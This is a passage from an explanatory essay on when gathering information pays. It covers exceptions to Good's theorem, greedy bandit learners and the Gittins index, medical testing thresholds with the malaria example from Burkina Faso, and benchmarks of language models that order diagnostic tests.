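### Infinitely many possible results

The remaining exception involves probabilities that violate countable additivity, the standard axiom that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Some theorists require this only for finite lists. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that an agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive may pay to avoid free evidence.

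Suppose a fair coin is tossed out of an agent's sight and a machine prints a positive whole number. If the coin landed heads, the machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If it landed tails, every number is equally likely. Finite additivity allows this if each number has probability zero under tails, but countable additivity does not, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Every number has a positive probability under heads and zero probability under tails, so the agent becomes certain of heads whatever number it sees. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails has an expected value of −0.5 before the agent sees the number, but the agent will accept the bet after seeing any number. It would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to see the number.

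Good's proof assumes that the chances of the possible results add up to 1 under every hypothesis, but here they add up to 0 under tails. The problem disappears if the machine can print only a finite number of results. If it prints "more than ten" for every number above ten, that result almost always means tails, so the agent declines the bet. The evidence is then worth almost 0.5, nearly as much as seeing the coin. Any real instrument has a finite number of readings, so this exception is a reason to be careful with infinite models.

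### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow do not think that "look before you leap" is always good advice, even when looking is free. They propose instead that a rational agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent then chooses among all the ways of matching acts to answers. These include doing the same thing whatever the answer is, so its best choice cannot be worse than its best choice among the original acts. The argument needs only a consistent ranking of acts, so it also holds for agents that violate independence.

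The agent can make its bet depend on a fact without learning that fact. For example, it could program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of. Looking is good advice when it is a way of making the bet depend on the fact, but in the troublesome cases it isn't. The cautious agent with two coins can arrange to bet whether or not they match, which is worth 1, the same as staying ignorant. The risk-averse agent can keep gamble A. With the clock, the person would like to bet on odd exactly when the true position is odd, but a glance doesn't let them do that.

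Ye extends the idea to choices between two sources of evidence, using Blackwell's comparison of tests. Adding random errors to a 90% reliable weather forecast can reproduce an 80% reliable one, so an agent with the better forecast can follow every plan for taking an umbrella that the worse one allows, and some better plans too. More informative evidence is therefore never worse for a resolute agent, one that is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand.

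Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should be resolute, sticking to its earlier plan even if it later wants something else. On the rival view, agents should predict what they will want later and plan around it, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Bradley and Steele's committee members reason this way when they vote against learning. The dispute matters less if the agent can bind itself, for instance with a standing order to a broker. In Osborne's game, however, binding oneself to a plan that varies with the state does not remove the harm. The first player will distrust anyone who can tailor their choice to the state, even through a machine, so the second player does better by visibly committing to the steady option.

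### Which exceptions an ordinary person could meet

Ordinary people often have reason to doubt their own later judgment or someone else's. They also negotiate with others who react to what they know, and spoil novels for themselves by learning the ending early. An assumption of Good's proof plainly fails in each of these situations, so these cases limit where the theorem applies without casting doubt on it.

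Vague beliefs and aversion to risk are common too, and the Allais preferences show that many people do not maximise expected utility. But evidence harms such people only if it arrives when it would change their choice and they cannot commit to a choice beforehand. With vague beliefs, the evidence must also have an unusual structure, like the two coins, in which every possible answer makes the person less sure. These cases can occur in everyday life but are probably rare, and it is still disputed whether the evidence or the decision rule is to blame.

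The other exceptions depend on stranger assumptions. The boxes case requires someone who can reliably predict the agent's choices, the clock case requires a contested theory of what evidence is, and the printed-number case requires an infinite list of results and a nonstandard kind of probability.

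## Greedy learners that stop investigating too soon, from 1974

In the tiger problem, listening is a separate action that the agent can take before it opens a door. Often no such action exists, and the agent can only learn how good an option is by trying it, as with a new restaurant, an untested drug or an unfamiliar route to work. In these cases, a greedy agent's choices also determine which options it never learns about, though it doesn't take this into account.

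### The bandit problem

The standard model is called a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown average payoff. After each choice, it sees only the payoff of the option it took. It tries to earn as much as possible in total.

This is planning under partial observability where the hidden state, the list of true average payoffs, never changes. Suppose each option pays either 1 or 0, and the agent starts by treating every payoff rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its belief state is then a count of successes and failures for each option. It expects an option with s successes and f failures to pay (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) next time. The Bellman equation for beliefs applies without change, so in principle the agent can calculate the best plan exactly.

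The number of belief states grows quickly. After 100 choices between two options there are 176,851 possible sets of counts, and with ten options there are more than 10²¹.

### One unlucky start

Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the agent has tried each once. A greedy agent takes the option with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better option has failed and the worse one has succeeded, so their averages are 0 and 1. The agent then takes the worse option, whose average falls towards 0.4 but never reaches 0 because it includes the first success. The agent therefore never tries the better option again, and over 1,000 choices it collects a total reward of about 400 instead of 600.

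The full chance of this outcome is higher, at least 0.256. With probability 0.24 both options fail at first, and an agent that breaks ties at random keeps trying both until one succeeds. The worse option succeeds first in 40% of these cases, which adds 0.096.

More initial data lowers a greedy agent's risk of being trapped, but sometimes only slowly. If the agent starts with ten trials of each option, the chance that the better one fails every time is only about 0.0001, but less extreme results can also trap it. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that when the options are close in quality, the chance that the agent never takes the better one again is at least a fixed multiple of 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each. Four times as much data only halves this minimum. The result holds while the gap between the options is smaller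 than roughly 1/√N, and beyond that the minimum falls much faster.

### Optimism, random sampling and the Gittins index

An agent can avoid the trap by giving an option some credit for being unfamiliar. One method is optimism. The agent scores each option by its average plus a bonus of √(η/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the option and η sets how optimistic it is. If η is fixed at 0.1, the better option scores 0.32 after its one failure, and the worse option may stay above that for good. The algorithm UCB1 therefore raises η in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The score of a neglected option then keeps rising until the agent tries it again. (Curiosity rewards for learning machines use a related bonus.)

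Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness instead. The agent draws one possible payoff rate for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. After the unlucky start, the better option gets the higher draw one time in six. Once the agent has learned that the worse option pays 0.4, that chance is 36% in every round, because the agent still knows so little about the better one.

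Regret is how far an agent's total reward falls short of the total from always taking the best option. Under UCB1 and Thompson sampling, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The greedy agent's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Neither method calculates the value of learning. With one round left, Thompson sampling still takes the worse-looking option one time in six, even though it can no longer use what it learns. The Gittins index, from work that John Gittins and a colleague published in 1974, accounts for the value of learning when an agent discounts future rewards. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between accepting that payment forever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. Weitzman's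 reservation price for a closed box works the same way. If the options are independent and an option's prospects change only when the agent takes it, the best plan is always to take the option with the highest index. The agent can therefore evaluate each option separately.

For example, suppose a new option pays 1 every round with probability 0.2 and otherwise never pays, and the discount factor is 0.9. A sure 0.5 per round is worth 5 in total. Trying the new option once, and returning to the sure one if it fails, is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.6. The two plans are worth the same when the sure option pays 0.714 per round, which is the new option's index. A greedy agent would value the new option at only 0.2.

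The table applies these rules to the unlucky start, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the Gittins index.

| Rule | Score of the better option after one failure | Score of the worse option after many trials | Does the agent return to the better option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0.4 | Never |
| Optimism with η fixed at 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.4 | Not always |
| UCB1 | Rises over time | Close to 0.4 | Always |
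| Thompson sampling | Random, 0.33 on average | Close to 0.4 | Always |
| Gittins index | 0.50 | Close to 0.4 | Always |

### Rational agents that settle on the worse option

The Gittins agent can still end up with the worse option. If the better one fails on both of its first two trials, its index falls to 0.38, and the worse option's index may stay above that forever. Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) brought this point into economics. His agent is a monopolist that does not know how many customers will buy at each price, so each price is an option with an unknown payoff. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he asked whether a seller that follows the best possible plan is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. Rothschild showed that in general it is not. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in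 *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, give the strongest form of the result for independent options, which is that if the agent discounts future rewards at all, its best plan always has some chance of settling on a worse option.

This failure is different from greed. Take the new option with an index of 0.714. If the sure option yields 0.5, a greedy agent makes a mistake by refusing to try the new one, because it loses 0.6 in expected total payoff by its own beliefs and discounting. If the sure option yields 0.75, trying the new one is worth 7.4 and staying is worth 7.5, so the rational agent stays. In one case out of five it misses a payoff of 1 per round forever, but it has made no mistake, because the chance of finding something better doesn't make up for the payoff it expects to lose by looking. Patience reduces this failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index rises to 0.96 and the agent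 tries the new option.

Harrison and colleagues describe another way learning can stop. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. Under the first, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and under the second with probability 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, a customer buys with probability 0.5 under either curve, so the seller can't tell from sales at that price which curve is correct.

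A seller that maximises expected revenue from the next customer charges 1 when its belief in the second curve is 2/3. Its belief then never changes, and it earns 0.50 per customer instead of the 0.54 or 0.53 it could earn if it knew which curve was correct. Sellers that start with other beliefs can also get stuck, because as the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1, each sale reveals less, and the belief moves more slowly. Harrison and colleagues found that this often happens. They also tested two modified rules that avoid the problem and keep the expected loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

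Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even a seller that accounts for the value of experiments can stop learning too soon if it discounts the future. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends this result to agents with several unknowns, provided they are impatient enough.

### When the greedy algorithm succeeds

Greedy agents sometimes succeed, because taking one option can reveal something about the others. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this is enough. In their setting, the agent knows which combinations of average payoffs are possible but not which one is true. After each round, it finds the combination that best fits the data and takes the option with the highest average payoff in that combination.

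The result depends on whether the problem contains a decoy, which is a possible but false combination of average payoffs in which a suboptimal option has its true average but appears to be the best. An agent that believes the decoy takes that option, sees the average payoff it expected, and has no reason to change its mind. If there is no decoy, regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever data the agent starts with. If there is a decoy, an agent that starts with a single trial of each option has a positive chance of taking the suboptimal option forever.

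The agent can succeed if, for example, it knows that the payoff rates of its two options add up to 1. Suppose the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4. After the unlucky start, the agent takes the worse option and its average falls towards 0.4. It can then infer that the other option pays 0.6, and switches. If it didn't know the sum, it couldn't rule out that the other option pays 0.2, and that possibility is a decoy.

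For example, a greedy agent can fail on a machine with two switches. Each switch adds some amount to the payoff when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. The true amounts are 0.5 and 0.2, so the best setting is both up, which pays 0.7. Setting only the first switch up pays 0.3. If the amounts were 0.2 and −0.1, that setting would also pay 0.3, but it would be the best one, because both up would pay only 0.1. An agent that settles on these wrong amounts never finds the better setting, even though every trial gives information about both switches.

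Slivkins and colleagues prove that decoys exist for almost every problem of this linear kind, and for almost every problem where the agent knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. They also show that without a decoy, any algorithm succeeds if it avoids options it already knows to be worse, so when a greedy learner succeeds in these problems, it is because the problem is easy.

The full result requires a finite number of options and possible combinations. For infinitely many combinations there is a partial version, which leaves some borderline problems undecided. The chance of failure that the theorem guarantees can also be extremely small, and when greed succeeds, the loss can include a large constant. The theorem therefore shows whether greed eventually works, but not how much a greedy learner loses over a few hundred rounds.

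### Groups in which each member acts greedily

Customers who read reviews and then buy the product that looks best collectively act like one greedy agent. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) studied a group in which each person chooses once and can see every earlier choice and its result. In the better-known models of herding, people copy each other because they cannot see what others know. The people in this group share all their information, but they fail because nobody gathers what is missing.

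The researchers let each customer score a product anywhere within a margin around its average, with the width set by a parameter η. The group can still settle on the worse product, though the probability shrinks exponentially as η grows. Pessimists do about as badly as people who trust the averages. Optimists do better, and a group with only a fraction q of them loses little more than a group made up entirely of optimists, apart from a one-time loss proportional to 1/q.

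*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that the problem persists even when each person chooses several times and so has their own reasons to explore. In a simplified example, a familiar product satisfies 40% of the time and a new one 60% of the time, though customers start with no idea how good the new one is. If each customer buys once, the first tries the new product, and if it fails, which has probability 0.4, nobody tries it again. If each customer buys four times, a customer who has seen one failure can expect 1.64 satisfying purchases on average by trying the new product again, compared with 1.60 by buying only the familiar one. After two failures, trying it again yields only 1.47 on average, so the group gives up on the new product for good with a probability of at least 0.16.

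In general, people stop trying an option once it looks so bad that even a string of successes within one person's turn would not make it look better than the alternative. The 2026 result covers two options and any fixed number of choices per person, assuming that each trial has a small cost and people may skip a turn. It guarantees a minimum chance of failure that falls exponentially with the number of choices per person, but nobody knows how fast the actual chance falls. One exception is when people care only about their best result and cannot skip. Someone who succeeds on the first try then no longer cares what they choose next, and may pick the neglected option at random.

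### The case for greed

The best argument for greedy agents is that varied circumstances can make them explore without ever choosing an option that looks worse. Suppose a service recommends films, and a film's appeal is a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights. If the available films vary enough from day to day, a service that always recommends the most promising one will eventually recommend films with every mix of features, and so learn all the weights. Slivkins and colleagues prove that there is no decoy in such a case as long as each option's features can vary in every direction independently of the others, and that even small random variations are enough.

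The variety has to cover the right features. An agent may never recommend an option with a unique feature, such as the only documentary, if it wrongly expects that option to be bad. Without the weighted-sum assumption, when the agent knows only that similar films have similar appeal in similar circumstances, decoys are again common. In *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved a limit on what any method can achieve when the circumstances vary too little.

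Greedy learners also do well when there are very many options and a large number are nearly as good as the best, because the learner is likely to settle on one of these. In large experiments with realistic data, greedy algorithms have sometimes performed well and sometimes needed deliberate exploration. The alternatives to greedy algorithms can also go wrong, as the planner did in the chain problem with 40 unknown numbers.

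The other argument is about fairness, since the person who receives an experimental choice bears the risk while the benefit mostly goes to people who come later. Customers also choose for themselves, so a platform cannot make them experiment. Methods for encouraging them to do so are called *incentivized exploration*, and *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) stresses that the platform must not reveal everything it knows.

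Suppose product A has a quality of either 0.4 or 0.8, and product B has a quality of either 0 or 1, with even chances in both cases. The first customer buys A, which is better on average, and the platform learns its quality. If everyone can see that it is 0.8, nobody will ever try B, which averages 0.5. The platform can instead keep the result private and recommend B to the second customer whenever A's quality is 0.4, and one time in three when it is 0.8. A customer who is told to buy B can infer that A's quality is 0.4 with probability 0.75. A's expected quality is then 0.5, the same as B's, so the customer has no reason to refuse. When A's quality is 0.8, that customer gives up 0.3 on average, but half the time B's quality turns out to be 1 and every later customer gains 0.2.

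## Testing and treatment thresholds in medicine, from 1975

A doctor often has to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula for the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of running a test first. Like Wald's tester, the doctor can decide immediately or gather information first, but has only one test to use.

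### The treatment threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H. The doctor should treat when the gain is larger, which means when

p > H / (B + H).

With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, the threshold is 2/12, or 16.7%. At that probability, one patient in six has the disease. Treating all six gains 10 for the sick patient and loses 2 for each of the other five, so the net benefit is zero. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, and a larger ratio lowers it.

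### When a test is worth doing

Now suppose a test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 80% of those without it (its specificity). The test itself does harm of 0.1, perhaps through pain or delay. If leaving the patient untreated counts as 0, the other two plans are worth

treat without testing: 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

test, and treat if positive: 0.9 × 10p − 0.2 × 2(1 − p) − 0.1 = 9.4p − 0.5

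Testing beats leaving the patient untreated when p is above 0.5/9.4, or 5.3%. It beats treating without a test when p is below 1.5/2.6, or 57.7%. Pauker and Kassirer called these limits the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. For a test with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and harm T, they are

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + T) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

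The table shows the example at five probabilities of disease.

| Probability of disease | After a positive test | After a negative test | Value of treating without a test | Value of testing, and treating if positive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 0.4% | −1.64 | −0.22 | Leave untreated |
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | −1.40 | −0.03 | Leave untreated |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 1.60 | 2.32 | Test |
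| 60% | 87% | 16% | 5.20 | 5.14 | Treat |
| 80% | 95% | 33% | 7.60 | 7.02 | Treat |

At 3%, even a positive result leaves the probability of disease below 16.7%, so the doctor should not treat, whatever the test shows. At 80%, even a negative result leaves it above 16.7%, so the doctor should treat either way. The test has no value in these cases because, as in Good's theorem, no result would change the choice.

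In the rows for 5% and 60%, one of the results would change the treatment, but the average gain is only 0.07 and 0.04, which is less than the test's harm. A harmless test would be worth doing at probabilities from 4.3% to 61.5%. At the lower limit, a positive result brings the probability exactly to the treatment threshold, and at the upper limit, a negative result does.

The test is most valuable at 16.7%, where the doctor has no preference between treating and not treating. Its value there is 1.17 before subtracting the test's harm. If the harm were greater than 1.17, the two thresholds would meet and the test would not be worth doing for any patient.

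### Malaria in Burkina Faso

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied these formulas to patients with fever in rural clinics. They assumed that the drugs kill one patient in 10,000, which they thought was probably too high. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five and 0.14% of older patients. The treatment threshold is then 0.3% for young children and 7.1% for everyone else.

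A rapid blood test replaces each threshold with two. Counting only deaths, the researchers found the test worth doing in one of four groups.

| Patients with fever | Chance that malaria is the cause | Range in which to test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | Treat |
| Under five, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% | Treat |
| Five and over, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
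| Five and over, rainy season | 25.1% | 3.0% to 60.9% | Test |

The World Health Organization recommended testing all of these patients. However, the dry-season results are very close to the limits and depend on a guess about how dangerous the drugs are. If the drugs killed two patients in 10,000, the upper limit for young children in the dry season would roughly double, and testing them would be better.

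Including costs also changes the results. When Bisoffi and colleagues valued an averted death at up to €3,150 and put the standard drugs for an older patient at €2, the treatment threshold for older patients rose from 7.1% to 52.5%. In the rainy season, testing an older patient was worth at most €0.64, less than the test's price of €0.71. With these figures, clinics should neither test older patients nor give them the standard drugs, though a cheaper drug combination is still worth giving in the rainy season.

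The calculation assumes that staff act on the test result. Even an accurate test has no value if they ignore it, and Bisoffi and colleagues note that health workers in earlier studies often treated patients for malaria after a negative test.

### How doctors' thresholds compare

Researchers can find doctors' own thresholds by describing patients with different probabilities of disease and asking the doctors what they would do. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, did this with 200 American and Swiss clinicians. For influenza, American doctors began testing at a probability of 4.5% and Swiss doctors at 32%. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, Americans tested between 3.8% and 76%, and the Swiss between 0.7% and 58%. Both groups tested over a wider range for the heart condition, which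 makes sense because mistakes about it are more serious.

*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome. This lies between the American and Swiss figures, so doctors' intuitions were not far off. They were much further off for tuberculosis. When researchers asked 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists at what probability they would treat it, the median answer was 52.5%, but their own estimates of the harms of the disease and the treatment implied a threshold of 11.9%. A calculation from published data, leaving out costs and personal judgments, gave 2.7%.

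Doctors also rarely write down the probability that the method needs. *Finding an alternative diagnosis does not justify increased use of CT-pulmonary angiography* reviewed 850 patients who had a scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their doctors had recorded a probability before the scan in 2.4% of cases. For patients at low or intermediate risk, guidelines recommend a cheap blood test called D-dimer, and no scan if it is negative. According to *D-Dimer Use and Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis in Emergency Units*, studies in American hospitals found that as many as 38% to 55% of low-risk patients had a scan despite a negative D-dimer result or without having the blood test. Some of these scans may still have been useful, since 9.3% of the low-risk patients in the first study had a clot, but the findings suggest that doctors often skip the cheaper test that could have made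 the scan unnecessary.

### Regret

Some researchers object that the original model leaves out regret. A doctor may regret failing to treat a sick patient more than treating a healthy one, or the reverse. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) compared three versions of the threshold. The first used benefits and harms from published research. The second used the same formula, but with each doctor's own ratings of how much they would regret each mistake. The third combined the two.

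In one study, 41 physicians read six cases, three of pulmonary embolism and three of acute myeloid leukemia, and were told when the published figures would justify treatment. In all three embolism cases, the probability of a clot was 50%. As the benefit of treatment fell relative to its harm, the number who would treat fell from 41 to 40 to 16. The published figures still favored treatment in the last case, so 25 physicians went against advice they had just read. Their regret ratings help explain why. The median physician rated treating a patient without a clot and failing to treat a patient with one as about equally regrettable, which gives a treatment threshold of 51%, just above the patient's 50% probability.

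Across all 246 decisions, the first version matched the physicians' choices 68% of the time, the regret version 76% and the combined version 85%. The regret ratings came from the same physicians in the same survey, so some extra agreement is to be expected. In one case the combined version did worst, predicting 30 of the 41 decisions, while the published figures predicted all of them.

The reply is that regret changes only the inputs to the formula. A doctor's brief worry or lasting guilt can count as a harm like any other. Whether it should count is a separate question, because the patient bears the consequences of a decision that protects the doctor from regret. The physicians' choices cannot settle that question, since they show only what physicians do.

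### Several diseases at once

The formulas assume that the patient either has a particular disease or does not. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) call this a standard simplification in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*. It can give the wrong answer about whether to test. Suppose a patient with a fever has malaria with probability 0.8, pneumonia with probability 0.1, or a minor infection with probability 0.1. Malaria and pneumonia each have their own treatment, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2 as before, and the malaria test has the same accuracy and harm as the test above.

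If malaria were the only concern, the doctor should treat it without testing, because its probability is well above the 57.7% limit. But a negative test would raise the probability of pneumonia from 10% to 33%, which is above its treatment threshold, so the doctor would treat both diseases. The test is negative 24% of the time, and the change in treatment then gains 2 on average, so the test is worth 0.48, nearly five times its harm.

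Two thresholds are not enough when a test for one disease also gives evidence about another. The doctor then has to compare every combination of treatments after each result, as an agent does when it plans over beliefs. The two-threshold method can partly account for the second disease by counting a missed diagnosis among the harms of treating the wrong disease.

A related objection is that many treatments aim to prevent something that has not happened yet. A drug against strokes, for example, changes the probability of a stroke, and the doctor prescribing it is not looking for a hidden disease. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues argue that such problems are the most common kind in medicine and that the original model often does not apply to them. They reformulated it to cover these cases. In a simple version, the doctor compares the share of strokes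 the drug prevents with the harm it does to everyone who takes it. If it prevents a quarter of strokes, and a stroke is 20 times as bad as taking the drug, it is worth taking when the risk of a stroke is above 20%.

### Harms that are hard to state

A lost breast and a month of nausea are hard to quantify, and even harder to put on one scale. Nixon and colleagues think this is the main reason few doctors use the method. They suggest starting from the patient's probability of disease, p, and calculating how much worse one error must be than the other. Treatment is justified when failing to treat a sick patient is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating a healthy one. At a 20% probability, that is 4 times. For a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms, it is about 16 times. A doctor and patient can discuss whether one error is that much worse without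 giving either harm a number.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, had groups of postgraduate health students list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then divide 100 points among them. The share of points given to wrong action is the threshold. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, four groups set thresholds between 50% and 53%. When students in these sessions judged individual patient descriptions instead, their threshold was 36%. Two groups that considered a change of HIV treatment got 24% and 42%, so the result can depend heavily on who is in the group. The points method makes a group's reasons visible, but the group may still agree on a bad threshold.

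### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

A single test is the simplest case, but in practice a doctor asks questions and orders several tests, choosing each based on earlier results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how well doctors and AI systems do this, using 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or system starts with a few sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

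A language model with access to the full case stands in for the patient's record and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. In early trials, it answered "not available" when the published case did not include a test, but this gave away that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a result that fits the case. Physicians checked 508 of its answers and flagged eight, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

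A second language model scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis that scores 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's care would be largely the same. The cost is $300 for each visit plus the price of every test, using test prices from an American health system's 2023 price list.

The researchers also built an orchestrator, a program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The panel gives a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold.

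| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the orchestrator and no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrated panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

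One patient, hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The orchestrated version considered poisons in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. He admitted drinking it, and the panel confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. Nori and colleagues conclude that o3 on its own chose reasonable tests for the diseases it was considering, but didn't compare how much each test would reveal for its price.

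The orchestrator raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, with the largest gains for weaker models. For o3 and another of OpenAI's reasoning models, the standard version's accuracy gains were too small to be statistically significant, though its savings were large. These results, from models available by mid-2025, suggest that stronger models need less help reaching a diagnosis but still order unnecessary tests.

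### How fair the comparison is

The test conditions lowered the physicians' scores. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist. The researchers did not let them look anything up, because the answers are online, and asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and describe the physicians' results as a first approximation. Even the best physician got only 41% right, but the 20% figure is weak evidence of how a hospital would do with the same patients.

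The language models may also have seen the cases in training. To check this, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and the systems did about as well on them as on the rest. The physicians saw only these 56.

The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. Every patient has a disease interesting enough to publish, and none is healthy or has a minor illness. A system that always suspects a rare disease is therefore not penalized, although in an ordinary clinic it would send many healthy people for tests. The benchmark cannot measure that error, which Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold depends on. The cost figure also leaves out pain, risk and delay.

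The benchmark also differs from the threshold approach in rewarding a correct diagnosis rather than a correct treatment. The two usually go together, since the scoring accepts small errors that would not affect the patient's care. But if two diseases have the same treatment, a test that distinguishes them can earn a point on the benchmark without benefiting the patient.

### Agents that learn which tests to order

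Later researchers have trained smaller models to choose tests, whereas Nori and colleagues only gave instructions to existing ones. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,400 hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. Records show which tests a doctor ordered, but not which ones would have been best. The researchers therefore trained one model to make diagnoses and scored each possible test by how much its recorded result raised the logarithm of that model's probability for the correct disease. They then trained a second model to prefer high-scoring tests. They report higher accuracy with fewer tests than comparable methods.

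Like information gain, this score does not depend on whether a result would change the treatment. This omission may rarely matter with four conditions that need different care, but it would matter more with a longer list of diseases.

### Stopping with a guaranteed error rate

These systems stop when they are confident enough, but a language model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, add a separate rule for whether the agent gives its diagnosis, runs its next test or refers the patient for review. A second model estimates the chance that the current diagnosis is wrong. The agent gives its diagnosis as soon as this estimate is low enough, and refers the patient if the estimate is still too high after a set number of tests.

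They set two limits in advance. At most 25% of the agent's own diagnoses may be wrong, and it must diagnose at least 70% of patients itself, since otherwise it could avoid errors by referring nearly everyone. The chance of approving a rule that breaks either limit must be at most 5%. To check a rule, they fix every detail and then test it on patients whose data were not used to design it.

In one such check, the agent diagnosed 280 of 367 patients and got 51 of those diagnoses (18%) wrong. If the rule's true error rate were 25%, the chance of so few errors would be less than 0.5%. If its true diagnosis rate were only 70%, the chance of diagnosing at least 280 patients would be just as low. Both chances are below 5%, so the rule passes. With 68 errors (24%), it would fail, because a rule with a 25% error rate does at least that well about 40% of the time.

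Unlike Wald's test, Wu and Rus's method does not require knowing how likely each result is under each hypothesis, and its guarantee holds even if the second model's estimates are poor. But the method needs new patients from the same population as the future ones. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all patients, and in Wu and Rus's own data the rule failed for some diagnoses.

The guarantee does not yet apply to Wu and Rus's results, because they had seen the correct diagnoses for the test patients while developing the method. They call the figures exploratory and say the results do not support using the system on patients. On the final 367 patients, their main rule diagnosed 79% and was wrong in 16.9% of those cases, after 0.68 tests on average. The agent's own stopping rule diagnosed everyone and was wrong 30.8% of the time, after 1.53 tests. Part of that gap arises because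 the main rule referred the harder cases. When the agent's own rule could also refer patients, the gap in error rates shrank to 6.3 percentage points. The method was also unstable, with the main rule meeting both requirements in only six of the 20 ways Wu and Rus divided the development patients.

Running all the tests made this agent less accurate. Its error rate was 28.3% from the patient's history alone, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after all of them. Good's theorem rules this out for an agent that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the agent must have misread some of what it saw. Many of the later tests had no recorded result, which may also have misled it. For an agent like this, a good stopping rule protects patients from misread evidence as well as from unnecessary tests.

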